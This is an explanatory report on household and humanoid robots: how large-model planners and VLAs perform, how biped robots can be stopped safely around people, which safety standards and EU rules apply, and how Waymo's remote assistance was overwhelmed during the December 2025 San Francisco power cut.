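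The robot explores the room before it starts work. Astra chooses where the robot goes, and the robot records video, laser scans and its own joint positions. Astra builds a three-dimensional simulation of the room from these records, so its plans can include objects that are out of view. In one demonstration, a person asks for medicine that is in a closed drawer. Astra finds the drawer in its stored images, and the robot fetches the medicine and hands it over. In the other demonstration, the robot gathers coffee bags and throws away cartons of spoiled milk and juice.

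Huh and colleagues show the complete system in these two filmed demonstrations, both in the same kitchen, and report no success rate or number of attempts for them. The clips of individual skills are sped up, mostly to 1.25 times normal speed but up to 14 times for taking an object out of a drawer. The team had not trained the system on this kitchen, but the robot had explored it before the demonstrations.

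HomeBody is still a notable change from 2025, when Black, Brown and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a planner above π0.5's movement stage. GPT-4 did worse than every other arrangement they tested. π0.5's own planning did best, beating even a human expert who chose the steps. Astra is a far stronger model than GPT-4, so the old result is weak evidence of what Astra could do in that role. But nobody has yet published a direct comparison between HomeBody and a robot with a VLA on the same tasks.

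The skill library also limits what the robot can do. A general "pick" skill works for a carton, but folding a crumpled shirt requires constant adjustment as the cloth moves. Engineers would have to add a folding skill, and they might well use a VLA to build it. HomeBody is therefore a good argument for doing without a VLA when a job consists of familiar, separable actions, but a weaker argument for doing without one for laundry.

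### Are these robots "weakly embodied"?

Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, argue that robots built around large models make little use of their bodies, even when they have arms and cameras, and call them "weakly embodied". They judge systems from 2022 to 2024 by a list of principles from earlier research on embodiment.

| Principle | Hoffmann and Patni's charge |
|---|---|
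| Behaviour comes from the controller, body and surroundings together | The behaviour is all in the large model |
| A suitable body makes control easier | The robots have standard arms and grippers, and the model often commands only the gripper's position |
| Well-placed sensors make perception easier | The models need ordinary camera images |
| Acting helps an agent perceive | The robots learn from recordings of a person driving them |
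| Many loops run in parallel at different speeds | One loop connects sensors to motors, often at only 3–10 Hz |
| Brain, body and task should match in complexity | A huge model controls a simple body through a few coarse commands |

A sensor's layout can simplify the processing that follows, as it does in a fly's eye. Objects to the side sweep across the eye faster than objects ahead, and the eye compensates by packing its facets more densely towards the front. The same simple motion-detecting circuit can then serve the whole eye. A model built for ordinary photographs can't easily benefit from a sensor like this.

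Layered controllers address the criticism about speed. Helix 02 has loops at 200 and 1,000 Hz, and its fast layer responds to the state of the body without waiting for the planner. It is less clear whether π0.5 is fast enough. It issues 50 targets a second, but if it pauses between action chunks, it takes a new picture less than twice a second, which would make its visual loop slower than the ones Hoffmann and Patni criticised.

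Helix 02 also weakens the criticism about sensors, because its palm cameras can see objects that its hands block from its head cameras. It also uses its hip and foot, which shows that a VLA can control more of a body than a gripper. But the robot still commands every joint throughout, so this is not morphological computation, in which the body does part of the work without commands. Hoffmann and Patni could reasonably say that the mechanics of the body remain largely unused.

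The criticism that all the behaviour comes from the model seems too strong for π0.5. The model doesn't plan a whole task in advance. After a failed grasp, it often looks again and retries, and its next action depends on where the object has ended up. The criticism better fits a system that writes a long plan and carries it out without checking the results.

The mismatch in size remains. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Physical Intelligence model with about 5 billion parameters, of which 860 million are in the part that generates movements. Whether this is a fault depends on how a large model's added delay and energy use compare with the benefit of its general knowledge, which lets a robot recognise an unfamiliar kitchen object. The principle of balance comes from studies of animals and simple robots, and it doesn't by itself show that a smaller model would do housework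 better.

### The kitten experiment

The most serious criticism is about how the robots learn. Hoffmann and Patni illustrate it with an experiment Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Held and Hein raised kittens in darkness, then put them in pairs in a round enclosure. One kitten walked freely, and its movements pulled the other around on a small trolley. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

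Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens stretched out their paws correctly to meet a surface, avoided an apparent drop and blinked at approaching objects. Only the kittens that had walked could do all three. The others had seen the world move, but this was not enough for them to learn to guide their own movements by sight.

Hoffmann and Patni compare a robot that learns from recordings to the kitten on the trolley, because a person chooses the movements that carry the robot's cameras around. They acknowledge one important difference, since the recordings can include the motor commands, whereas the passive kitten had no access to those of the other kitten. The robot still can't try an action of its own and find out what happens.

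π0.5 learned its movements by imitating demonstrations, and it can nevertheless tidy rooms it has never seen. This rules out the strongest version of the analogy, in which a passive learner can't acquire visually guided behaviour at all. Hoffmann and Patni's own conclusion is more modest. They write that learning without one's own actions is "bound to be inefficient", and the way to test that is to let a robot practise.

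### Learning from attempts and corrections

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, did this with a later Physical Intelligence model on a robot with two fixed arms. They trained the model on demonstrations of a task, then had it practise in rounds. In some attempts, an expert watched and took over when the robot made a mistake. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure.

A second network learned from these records to predict how many steps remained until success. The team used its predictions to judge whether each stretch of movement had helped:

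advantage = predicted steps remaining before − steps taken − predicted steps remaining after

If the network predicts 100 remaining steps, the robot takes ten, and the prediction falls to 80, the advantage is +10, because the robot saved ten steps. If the prediction falls only to 95, the advantage is −5. The team labelled actions "positive" if their advantage was above a threshold or if they were human corrections, labelled the rest "negative", and trained the VLA on both. When the robot worked, they gave the model the "positive" label so that it would choose the better kind of action.

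Throughput in the table is the number of successful completions per hour. The changes are relative to the same model after training on demonstrations.

| Task | Practice | Success after practice | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections | Over 90% | Up by 50% |
| Cardboard boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | About 90% for folding and for labelling | Doubled |
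| Double espresso | Attempts and corrections | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | Attempts and corrections | Below 90% | More than doubled |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections | 97% | Not the focus of the test |

Failure rates fell by about half on the espresso and varied laundry tasks. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. The T-shirt results are the most relevant to the kitten experiment because no person corrected the robot during practice. Its own attempts, each labeled at the end, were enough to eliminate a specific mistake. Hoffmann and Patni were right that robots can improve a good deal beyond what they learn from demonstrations alone.

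The robot still needed people to judge its attempts and put everything back afterwards. The model learned only between rounds, when engineers retrained it on the collected data. The robot also explored very little, mostly repeating what it could already do with small random variations.

Ai and colleagues trained the newer π0.7 on good and bad attempts at tasks, including attempts by specialised models that had practised. They labelled each attempt with its speed, its quality and any mistakes, so an operator can ask for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. The researchers report that this one model matches much more specialised ones at tasks such as making espresso, without additional training for the task.

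People can also correct π0.7 in words, for instance by talking the robot through putting a sweet potato in an air fryer one step at a time. Engineers can then use the record of that coaching to train the planning part, so the robot can do the task without the coach. Coaching is easier than driving the arms remotely, but it works only if the robot can already perform each step.

### Moving skills between bodies

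Collecting data on one kind of robot is slow, so developers combine data from many kinds. Only 2.4% of the examples in π0.5's first stage of training came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest included data from fixed arms in homes and various robots in laboratories, as well as pictures and questions from the web. Black, Brown and colleagues used command lists of the same length for every robot, filling the unused places with zeros for robots with fewer joints.

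The mobile robots did significantly worse at tidying when the team left out training data from either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots, and worse still without both. Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to tidying, but it made the robots worse at picking out kinds of object they had not seen in training.

Hoffmann and Patni ask whether such "cross-embodiment" learning is a contradiction in terms, since embodiment researchers hold that different bodies need different brains. They attribute its early success to the models leaving out most of the differences between bodies. One large project combined 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, but its model represented each robot only as a gripper with a position, an angle and an open or closed state. Hoffmann and Patni expect that the more details of each body a model represents, the less it can share between bodies.

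π0.7 puts some pressure on that view. It folded T-shirts with a robot that had never had any training in folding laundry, and Ai and colleagues report that it did as well as expert operators on their first attempts with that robot. This is a fair comparison for a new skill, since neither the model nor the operators had practised it on that machine, but practised operators would probably do better. The model can also command individual joints, so the result doesn't depend entirely on reducing the robot to a gripper. It remains to be seen how far such transfer extends to bodies with very different shapes.

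Human first-person video differs more from a robot's own experience than recordings of a remotely driven robot do. A head-mounted camera records what a person's hands do in a kitchen, but not the forces they apply or any commands that a robot could copy. In this respect, the video is closer to the passive kitten's experience.

π0.7 gets round part of this problem with a second model that generates pictures of the near future. Given the current view and the step "open the fridge door", it produces an image of the door open and the gripper in a suitable place. The VLA then works out movements that would make the scene look like that. Human video can help the picture model learn what a finished step looks like, while the robot data teaches the VLA how to get there. Ai and colleagues combined the video with many other sources, so the shirt-folding result is not evidence for the value of video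 on its own.

To train Figure's balance controller, engineers converted recorded human movements into joint positions for the robot, and the network practised following them in simulation. It took its style of movement from the recordings but learned to keep its balance by acting in the simulation.

### Household reliability in late 2026

The published evidence varies a great deal in quality, and the developers themselves produced all of it.

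| System | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Ten trials per task in each of three unfamiliar homes | Partial credit for unfinished jobs |
| π∗0.6 | Measured success rates, mostly over 90% | Separate practice for each task, with people resetting the scene |
| π0.7 | Comparisons with specialised models and human operators | Tests by the company that built it |
| Helix 02 | Films of a dishwasher task and of delicate handwork | No error rate or number of attempts |
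| HomeBody | Two filmed kitchen jobs | One kitchen and no success rate |

Success rates around 90% are impressive for making espresso or doing laundry, but they still mean regular failures. If a robot does ten such jobs a day and the failures are independent, it will complete all ten on only 35% of days. At a 97% success rate, it would do so on 74% of days. How serious a failure is also depends on the job, since a badly folded shirt only needs refolding, while a dropped glass leaves splinters on the floor.

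There is much less independent evidence. Robocurve's tests with Astra used blocks and bottles, and they measured a language model's direct control of robot arms rather than a robot's ability to run a household. Construction Physics advises readers to take company demonstrations "with a large grain of salt" and considers the abilities of robot AI still very limited, though it says this could change quickly.

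The evidence supports using these robots for a few practised tasks when somebody can deal with failures, but not yet leaving one alone in an unfamiliar home to do whatever needs doing. A convincing test would have outsiders choose homes and jobs, count every attempt, and record each time a person had to step in.

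## Stopping a humanoid robot that works among people

A heavy humanoid robot can injure a bystander just by falling over. Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, already does paid work in factories and warehouses. Its newest version, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

Every Digit robot that Agility has deployed so far works behind physical barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes the company's chief business officer, who says a warehouse can't put walls around each of 150 robots. Digit 5 is meant to work without barriers. Agility calls this "cooperative safety", meaning that a robot shares a space with people and keeps a safe distance from them. Without a barrier, people's safety depends on the robot detecting them and stopping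 in time.

### Why a power cut stops an arm but topples a biped

A protective stop can be very simple on an industrial arm with a fixed base. Two heavy-duty switches, called contactors, disconnect the motors, and the arm coasts or brakes to a standstill. The arm then needs no software or energy to stay still. Engineers can also estimate how often this arrangement will fail. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design in which the two contactors have a dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 690 million hours.

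A walking biped falls if its motors lose power, because they must constantly correct its balance. If Digit 5's centre of mass is about 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases up to 1.1 kJ, about as much as dropping its full 23 kg load from 5 m. A safety engineer quoted in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers told Mint they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids, but few of these robots have worked close to people yet.

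The standard EN 60204-1 divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Fixed arm | Balancing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Coasts or brakes to a halt | Falls |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has halted, then goes off | Halts and stays put | Falls, unless it has first reached a posture that needs no balancing |
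| 2 | Stays on after the machine has halted | Halts and holds its position | Stands for as long as its balance controller works |

Digit has a category 1 stop, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. On a biped, such a stop has to end in a stable posture. Digit 5 can squat into a sitting position when someone comes very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Sitting brings the robot's weight closer to the ground and should make it safer to switch off. The founder of Neura Robotics, a German company, told Mint that its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself.

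### When stopping causes the fall

A robot arm can brake as hard as its motors allow, but a biped that brakes too hard may tip over. Ding and colleagues therefore describe a biped's safe stop as a compromise that should be as short as possible without disturbing the robot more than its balance controller can handle. The best compromise depends on the moment in the stride, because the robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground but usually has to finish the step first when one foot is in the air.

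Some states leave no good option, for example a fast run or a sharp turn on uneven ground. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define a state's stoppability as

V(x) = the probability that the stop controller, starting from state x, brings the robot to a stable stand without a fall or forbidden collision on the way

A neural network estimates V while the robot works, and the monitor triggers the stop itself if the estimate drops below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, a robot whose V fell from 0.99 to 0.94 would stop while its chances of stopping safely were still good. If the robot stopped only when someone pressed the button, it might stop too late. The network learns from simulated stops because thousands of near-falls would wreck a real humanoid.

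Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, add a fallback for when an upright stop is unlikely to work. One network estimates the probability that the stop will succeed, and another estimates physical danger from the robot's tilt, height and speed. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable over several recent readings. Otherwise its joints switch to damping, in which they resist movement but no longer hold a posture, and the robot goes to the ground.

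On a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid smaller than Digit, the stop controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, but the controller became unreliable between 2 and 3 m/s. In a further 590 simulated trials, the danger estimate predicted the outcome well. Stops failed in 9 of 510 trials with the safer movements and in all 30 with the most dangerous ones.

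No factory would accept an emergency stop that failed once in 28 attempts. However, many of the recorded movements were much wilder than those in warehouse work, and a speed limit would prevent many of the failures. Of the stops the decision rule approved, 99.78% succeeded, and it wrongly approved 3.89% of those that were bound to fail. But if both figures describe the same simulated starts, the rule also rejected about 60,000 of the 173,259 stops that would have worked. In those cases, the robot would have gone to the floor unnecessarily, which is a poor outcome if somebody is standing beside it.

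### Keeping the AI model out of the stop

The model that chooses a robot's actions should have no control over whether the robot stops. The model may be causing the danger, for example by mistaking a person's arm for part of the load. It may also have crashed, or be several seconds into a computation. A typed instruction to stop would have to go through the model that had just failed, and the robot would keep moving until the model processed it.

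Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company developed its present design in stages. Digit first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell over whenever it lost contact with the controller. The next version carried its own safety controller, a dedicated industrial computer that can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also introduced the category 1 stop, which works when communication fails, and a control pendant for the customer's staff.

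Automation World reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d, the second-highest of five grades in the standard ISO 13849-1. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Agility's robots haven't run long enough to confirm such a rate for the whole robot. Claims Journal reports that they have operated for more than 65,000 hours. Even if they had never had a dangerous failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one in about 22,000 hours. Engineers therefore have to calculate the rate from the known reliability of each part.

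Ding and colleagues examined how much of a humanoid workplace such a calculation could cover. Their G1 carried small cubes between two points in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 m. A light curtain, a row of light beams, guarded the open side. If something broke a beam, a safety computer sent the robot a stop command over a wireless link. If the link failed, the robot stopped after a set time without a signal. The team cut the link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. Agility's earlier robot fell in the same situation.

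Ding and colleagues conclude that established methods can be used to assess the safety of the equipment as far as the wireless link. They illustrate this with figures from the Siemens reference design and leave the calculation for their own cell to later work. Beyond the link, the stop depended on an ordinary onboard computer and the manufacturer's own balance controller. Nobody had established a failure rate for either, so they don't claim a safety rating for the whole system. All four work for Siemens, which makes the cell's safety controller, but their conclusion does little to promote the company's products, since it leaves their own demonstration uncertified.

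A humanoid robot needs software to keep it upright, so its stop function can be independent of the model that plans its work but not of all its software. This is a reason to keep the balance controller small and separate, and to be cautious about robots such as Figure's Helix 02, in which a trained network has replaced balancing code that engineers could read.

AI also detects people for Digit 5's safety system. A light curtain reacts to anything that blocks a beam, but a trained detector can miss a person crouching behind a pallet. If it does, the stop never begins, even if the rest of the system works well. Agility Robotics accepts that it must measure how often its detection models fail and keep checking them after deployment, because their performance may drift when conditions change. It has not published a miss rate for Digit 5.

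### How far away a person has to be

Standards for robots near people include a method called speed and separation monitoring. The robot has to start stopping while the person is still far enough away that the two can't meet before it halts. The minimum distance is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_s + m

- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot. The usual figure for walking is 1.6 m/s.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes within the distance until the robot begins to brake.
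- T_s is the time the robot takes to stop once it is braking.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person during the reaction time.
- d_s is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- m is a margin for an outstretched arm and for errors in the measured positions.

If a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.4 s and 0.2 m to brake to a stop, and its reaction time is 0.1 s, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m before it stops. The robot covers 0.1 m before it brakes and 0.2 m while braking. With margins of 0.2 m, the required distance is 1.3 m. If the reaction time is 0.5 s, the required distance is 1.44 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.34 m.

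Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the separation the robot needs to stop safely, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. If the robot had to wait 2 s for a large model's reply, it would need 6.24 m, more than many warehouse aisles could provide.

In the cell where Ding and colleagues took their measurements, the biped needed between 0.3 and 1.0 s to come to rest, longer than the 0.12 s or less taken by detection, computing and communication. The last two rows of the table use these figures and assume that the robot is walking at 1 m/s and slows at a constant rate.

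| Case | Reaction time | Stopping time | Stopping travel | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with a fast reaction | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 0.2 m | 1.30 m |
| Example with a slow reaction | 0.5 s | 0.4 s | 0.2 m | 2.34 m |
| G1, quickest stop | 0.12 s | 0.3 s | 0.15 m | 1.14 m |
| G1, slowest stop | 0.12 s | 1.0 s | 0.5 m | 2.61 m |

A person may step forward at any point in the robot's stride, so the installer has to plan for the slowest stop. The wireless link normally took no more than 39 ms, but the safety system allowed up to 192 ms before treating the link as lost. With the longer delay, the slowest case needs a distance of 3.0 m, as much as the long side of the cell.

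Ding and colleagues used a simpler formula, from the standard ISO 13855, to place their light curtain:

S = K·T + C

K is the person's speed, T is the total time until the robot is still, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. The formula assumes the hazard is stationary, so it suits a press or a saw. Ding and colleagues point out that a humanoid can walk towards the curtain, so they limited the robot's speed and route.

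Neither formula accounts for a fall. If a robot as tall as Digit 5 topples, it can strike someone 1.81 m from its feet, so it could hit a person standing at the permitted distance of 1.3 m. If the balance controller might fail during the stop, the distance must be greater or the robot must lower itself.

Slowing down early also helps. A machine that approaches at 0.3 m/s instead of 1 m/s, and brakes equally hard, needs only 0.6 m. A biped may gain less, since it still has to finish its step. Agility's technology chief told TecnoAndroid that Digit 5 will respond according to where the person is: it can move aside or wait when someone is at a distance, and sit down when they come close. This should reduce complete shutdowns, which matters commercially because a robot that stops whenever anybody walks past gets little work done.

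### What Halos offers and who has checked it

Digit 5's detection of people will run on Halos for Robotics, a set of safety hardware and software from the chip company NVIDIA. Its main computer has a separate safety processor with its own power supply and clock, so the safety processor should keep working if the part that runs AI models crashes. The software can also keep AI programs and safety functions in isolated partitions. Another component uses cameras around the workplace to extend what the robot can detect, which could help it detect the person behind the pallet.

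These are sensible design choices, but the performance claims come from the vendor, NVIDIA. It describes the safety processor as "capable" of SIL 3, a demanding grade in the industrial standard IEC 61508. This means a manufacturer could use the processor in a system of that grade, but a robot containing it has not necessarily earned the grade. NVIDIA also lists more than 22,000 safety monitors and over 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety. These figures measure effort and are of little use in estimating how often a humanoid will fail to detect a person. Some of the robotics software was not ready for safety applications at launch, and NVIDIA shares its guidance on using the hardware for safety only under a confidentiality agreement.

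NVIDIA says that two independent German testing organisations, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have assessed its work against the relevant standards. These assessments deserve some weight, but they concern the platform, and the hardest problem for a humanoid is the controlled stop. Agility will also take Digit through NVIDIA's own inspection lab, which NVIDIA presents as preparation for final certification by a third party.

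Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that an earlier Digit passed a field inspection at a customer's warehouse by a test laboratory that the US workplace safety agency recognises. That robot worked behind barriers, and the inspection predates both Digit 5 and Halos for Robotics. No independent assessment of Digit 5 working among people appears to be public. Agility has time to obtain one, because techAU reports that early access is due in the first half of 2027 and general sale at the end of that year.

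### Standards and EU rules

Digit 5 will probably go on sale before a standard for robots of its kind exists.

| Rule | Status | Relevance to a balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Revised in 2025 | Covers industrial robots and their installation, but not the risks of a robot that moves around |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, with publication expected around mid-2028 | Written for balancing robots in workplaces |
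| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from January 2027 | Covers machinery sold in the EU, including robots |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Applies if the robot's AI counts as high-risk |

In the proposal for the new standard, BSI, the British standards body, described the gap in existing ones. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. The revised ISO 10218 is still useful for the arms and for separation monitoring. But Ding and colleagues stress that it assumes a robot is safe once it has stopped or lost power.

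ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers the new category of robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable if the power failed, whether they have legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it doesn't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will cover how companies install such robots.

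The ISO project won approval in May 2025 and has 36 months to finish, with more than 120 experts from 17 countries taking part, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards at the American trade association A3, in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. In September 2026, TecnoAndroid reported that the draft was still with the committee and that member countries had not yet voted on it. The manufacturer Agility is helping to write the standard, which brings the committee rare practical experience but also lets the company influence the rules for its own product. European standards bodies plan to adopt the result, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

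ISO standards are voluntary, although customers and regulators may insist on them. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces an older directive, is binding and will be in force when Digit 5 reaches Europe. It requires an independent body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A person detector that kept learning on the job would clearly qualify. It is debatable whether the phrase also covers a network whose parameters no longer change after the sale, and the answer may determine whether Digit 5 needs an independent assessment.

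Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to let people oversee those systems effectively. This includes letting a person interrupt the system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", which rules out a button that simply cuts a humanoid's power while it is walking. The duty was to take effect in 2026 and 2027, but the EU has postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A robot would more naturally fall under the later date. However, the AI Act overlaps with the machinery rules, so a manufacturer has to establish which law governs each duty.

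### Safe movements with harmful results

A robot can hurt somebody even if it keeps its distance, moves slowly and stops perfectly. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a robot to run a bath, "nice and toasty". If the robot fills it with water at 60 °C, the resident is scalded on getting in, although the robot only turned a tap gently and touched nobody. No force limit or separation distance would prevent this, because the danger comes from the action's consequences for that person, not from the robot's movements.

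Researchers call the ability to avoid such harm semantic safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a benchmark for it called ASIMOV. The researchers used hospital injury reports and images of real places to generate situations in which a robot might do something undesirable. A model judges what is acceptable, and they compare its answers with human judgements.

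The researchers also had models write "constitutions", sets of rules for a robot's behaviour, and amend them when they met awkward cases. With the best of these, a model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with rules written by people. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. Even so, disagreement in about one case in six is far too much for a care home.

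The score also needs careful reading, because a single disagreement about bathwater could be fatal while others would be harmless. A model that judges a written scene correctly may still misread a thermometer, or fail to notice that the resident has poor feeling in her legs. The benchmark measures only one of the abilities a robot needs, so a good score isn't enough to certify one.

The best protection against the scalding bath is probably a tap with a temperature limit. Like the onboard safety controller, it works regardless of the model's output. But engineers can add such limits only for dangers they foresee, and people will ask a general-purpose robot to do things nobody foresaw. Stop buttons help little with dangers like this one, because a supervisor watching the robot fill a bath sees nothing alarming.

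### Does it help to be in the same room?

A person beside a robot can see where it is heading and hear when a motor strains. Digit 5 also uses lights and sounds to signal that it is about to move. A robot's physical presence also changes how people respond to it, which might make them better or worse supervisors.

Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, reviewed 65 studies, published from 2003 to 2017, of how a robot's physical body affects how people interact with it. Many compared a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen or with a virtual character. Physical robots generally did better on measures such as enjoyment, trust and people's performance on a shared task. Most of these robots talked, taught or kept people company. The studies support using a physical robot to hold someone's attention, but few tested whether people noticed the robot's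 mistakes or stepped in at the right moment. Greater trust could make people less likely to do either.

In a worrying experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room (*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2016). It guided half of them badly. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. The robot pointed the way to an exit, although the participants could have left by the door they had come in by. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had watched it fail a few minutes earlier.

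In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in. Some may have assumed that a robot in a fire was there to guide them out, or that the university would not put them in real danger. The experiment did not include a robot on a screen, so it can't show that physical presence caused the excessive trust. It does show that seeing the robot in person, and seeing it fail, was not enough to make people doubt it under pressure. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for supervisors who are aware of this tendency to over-rely on a system, but it is hard to stay aware of it beside a machine that nearly always works.

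A supervisor on the spot also has little time to stop the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld pendant from FORT Robotics that lets a manager stop a Digit 5 immediately. If the manager needs 1 s to notice a problem and press the button, and this is used as the reaction time in the worked example, the required distance rises from 1.3 to 3.64 m. A manager can use the pendant to stop the robot when its sensors have missed an error, such as a badly stacked load, but cannot react fast enough to protect someone who steps out from behind a shelf two metres away.

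## Remote help for driverless cars: the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Companies that run driverless cars keep staff in remote offices to help when a car's software has low confidence about what to do. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sent so many requests for help at once that the staff couldn't keep up. Cars stood in the road while their requests were pending, and one stopped car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

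### From the first dark light to the end of service

The outage affected nearly a third of the city and, at its peak, 130,000 electricity customers, according to Fortune (2025). The table combines two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator. One is from Waymo (2026) and the other is from the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA, 2026), which also wrote on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

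| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| 14:18 | Firefighters set out for the electricity substation behind the outage, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 17:00 | The cars' requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car on the way |
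| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for a burning building, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction for a reply. Replies are usually prompt, but they were often slow that evening.

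Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, an average of nearly two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and qualified as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, treats the number of stops as a number of cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo says some of the stops had causes other than the power cut, such as ordinary congestion.

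The 7,000 successful crossings presumably include any car that waited ten minutes before crossing, so the figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city believes it missed many incidents because its staff had more urgent work than reporting them. It also concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

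Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote staff. Waymo instead blames the backlog of requests from the cars. The dispatchers' long waits on the hotline suggest that Waymo's staff were overloaded, which fits its explanation, but the cars' requests go through a separate channel. Waymo has not published the request records that could settle the question.

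### The car drives and a person advises

In February and March 2026, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to the US senator Edward Markey. Most of them offer only remote assistance. When a car encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a question and its sensor data to a remote worker, who answers the question or suggests a path. The car checks the suggestion against its current sensor data and may reject it. The car does all the steering and braking itself, so its fast driving loop runs entirely on board.

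According to Waymo's letter, its remote workers wait in a pool for requests rather than watch particular cars. A worker usually answers a request within seconds and then returns to the pool. The cars resolve most of their questions before anybody replies.

In full teleoperation, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Video has to reach the person and commands have to travel back, so the network delay adds to the driver's reaction time. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 ms for staff in the United States and 250 ms for staff abroad. The table shows how far a car would travel during the round trip if somebody drove it over those connections, assuming the same delay in both directions.

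| One-way delay | Round trip | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 16 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 300 ms | 4.2 m | 1.3 m |
| 250 ms | 500 ms | 6.9 m | 2.2 m |

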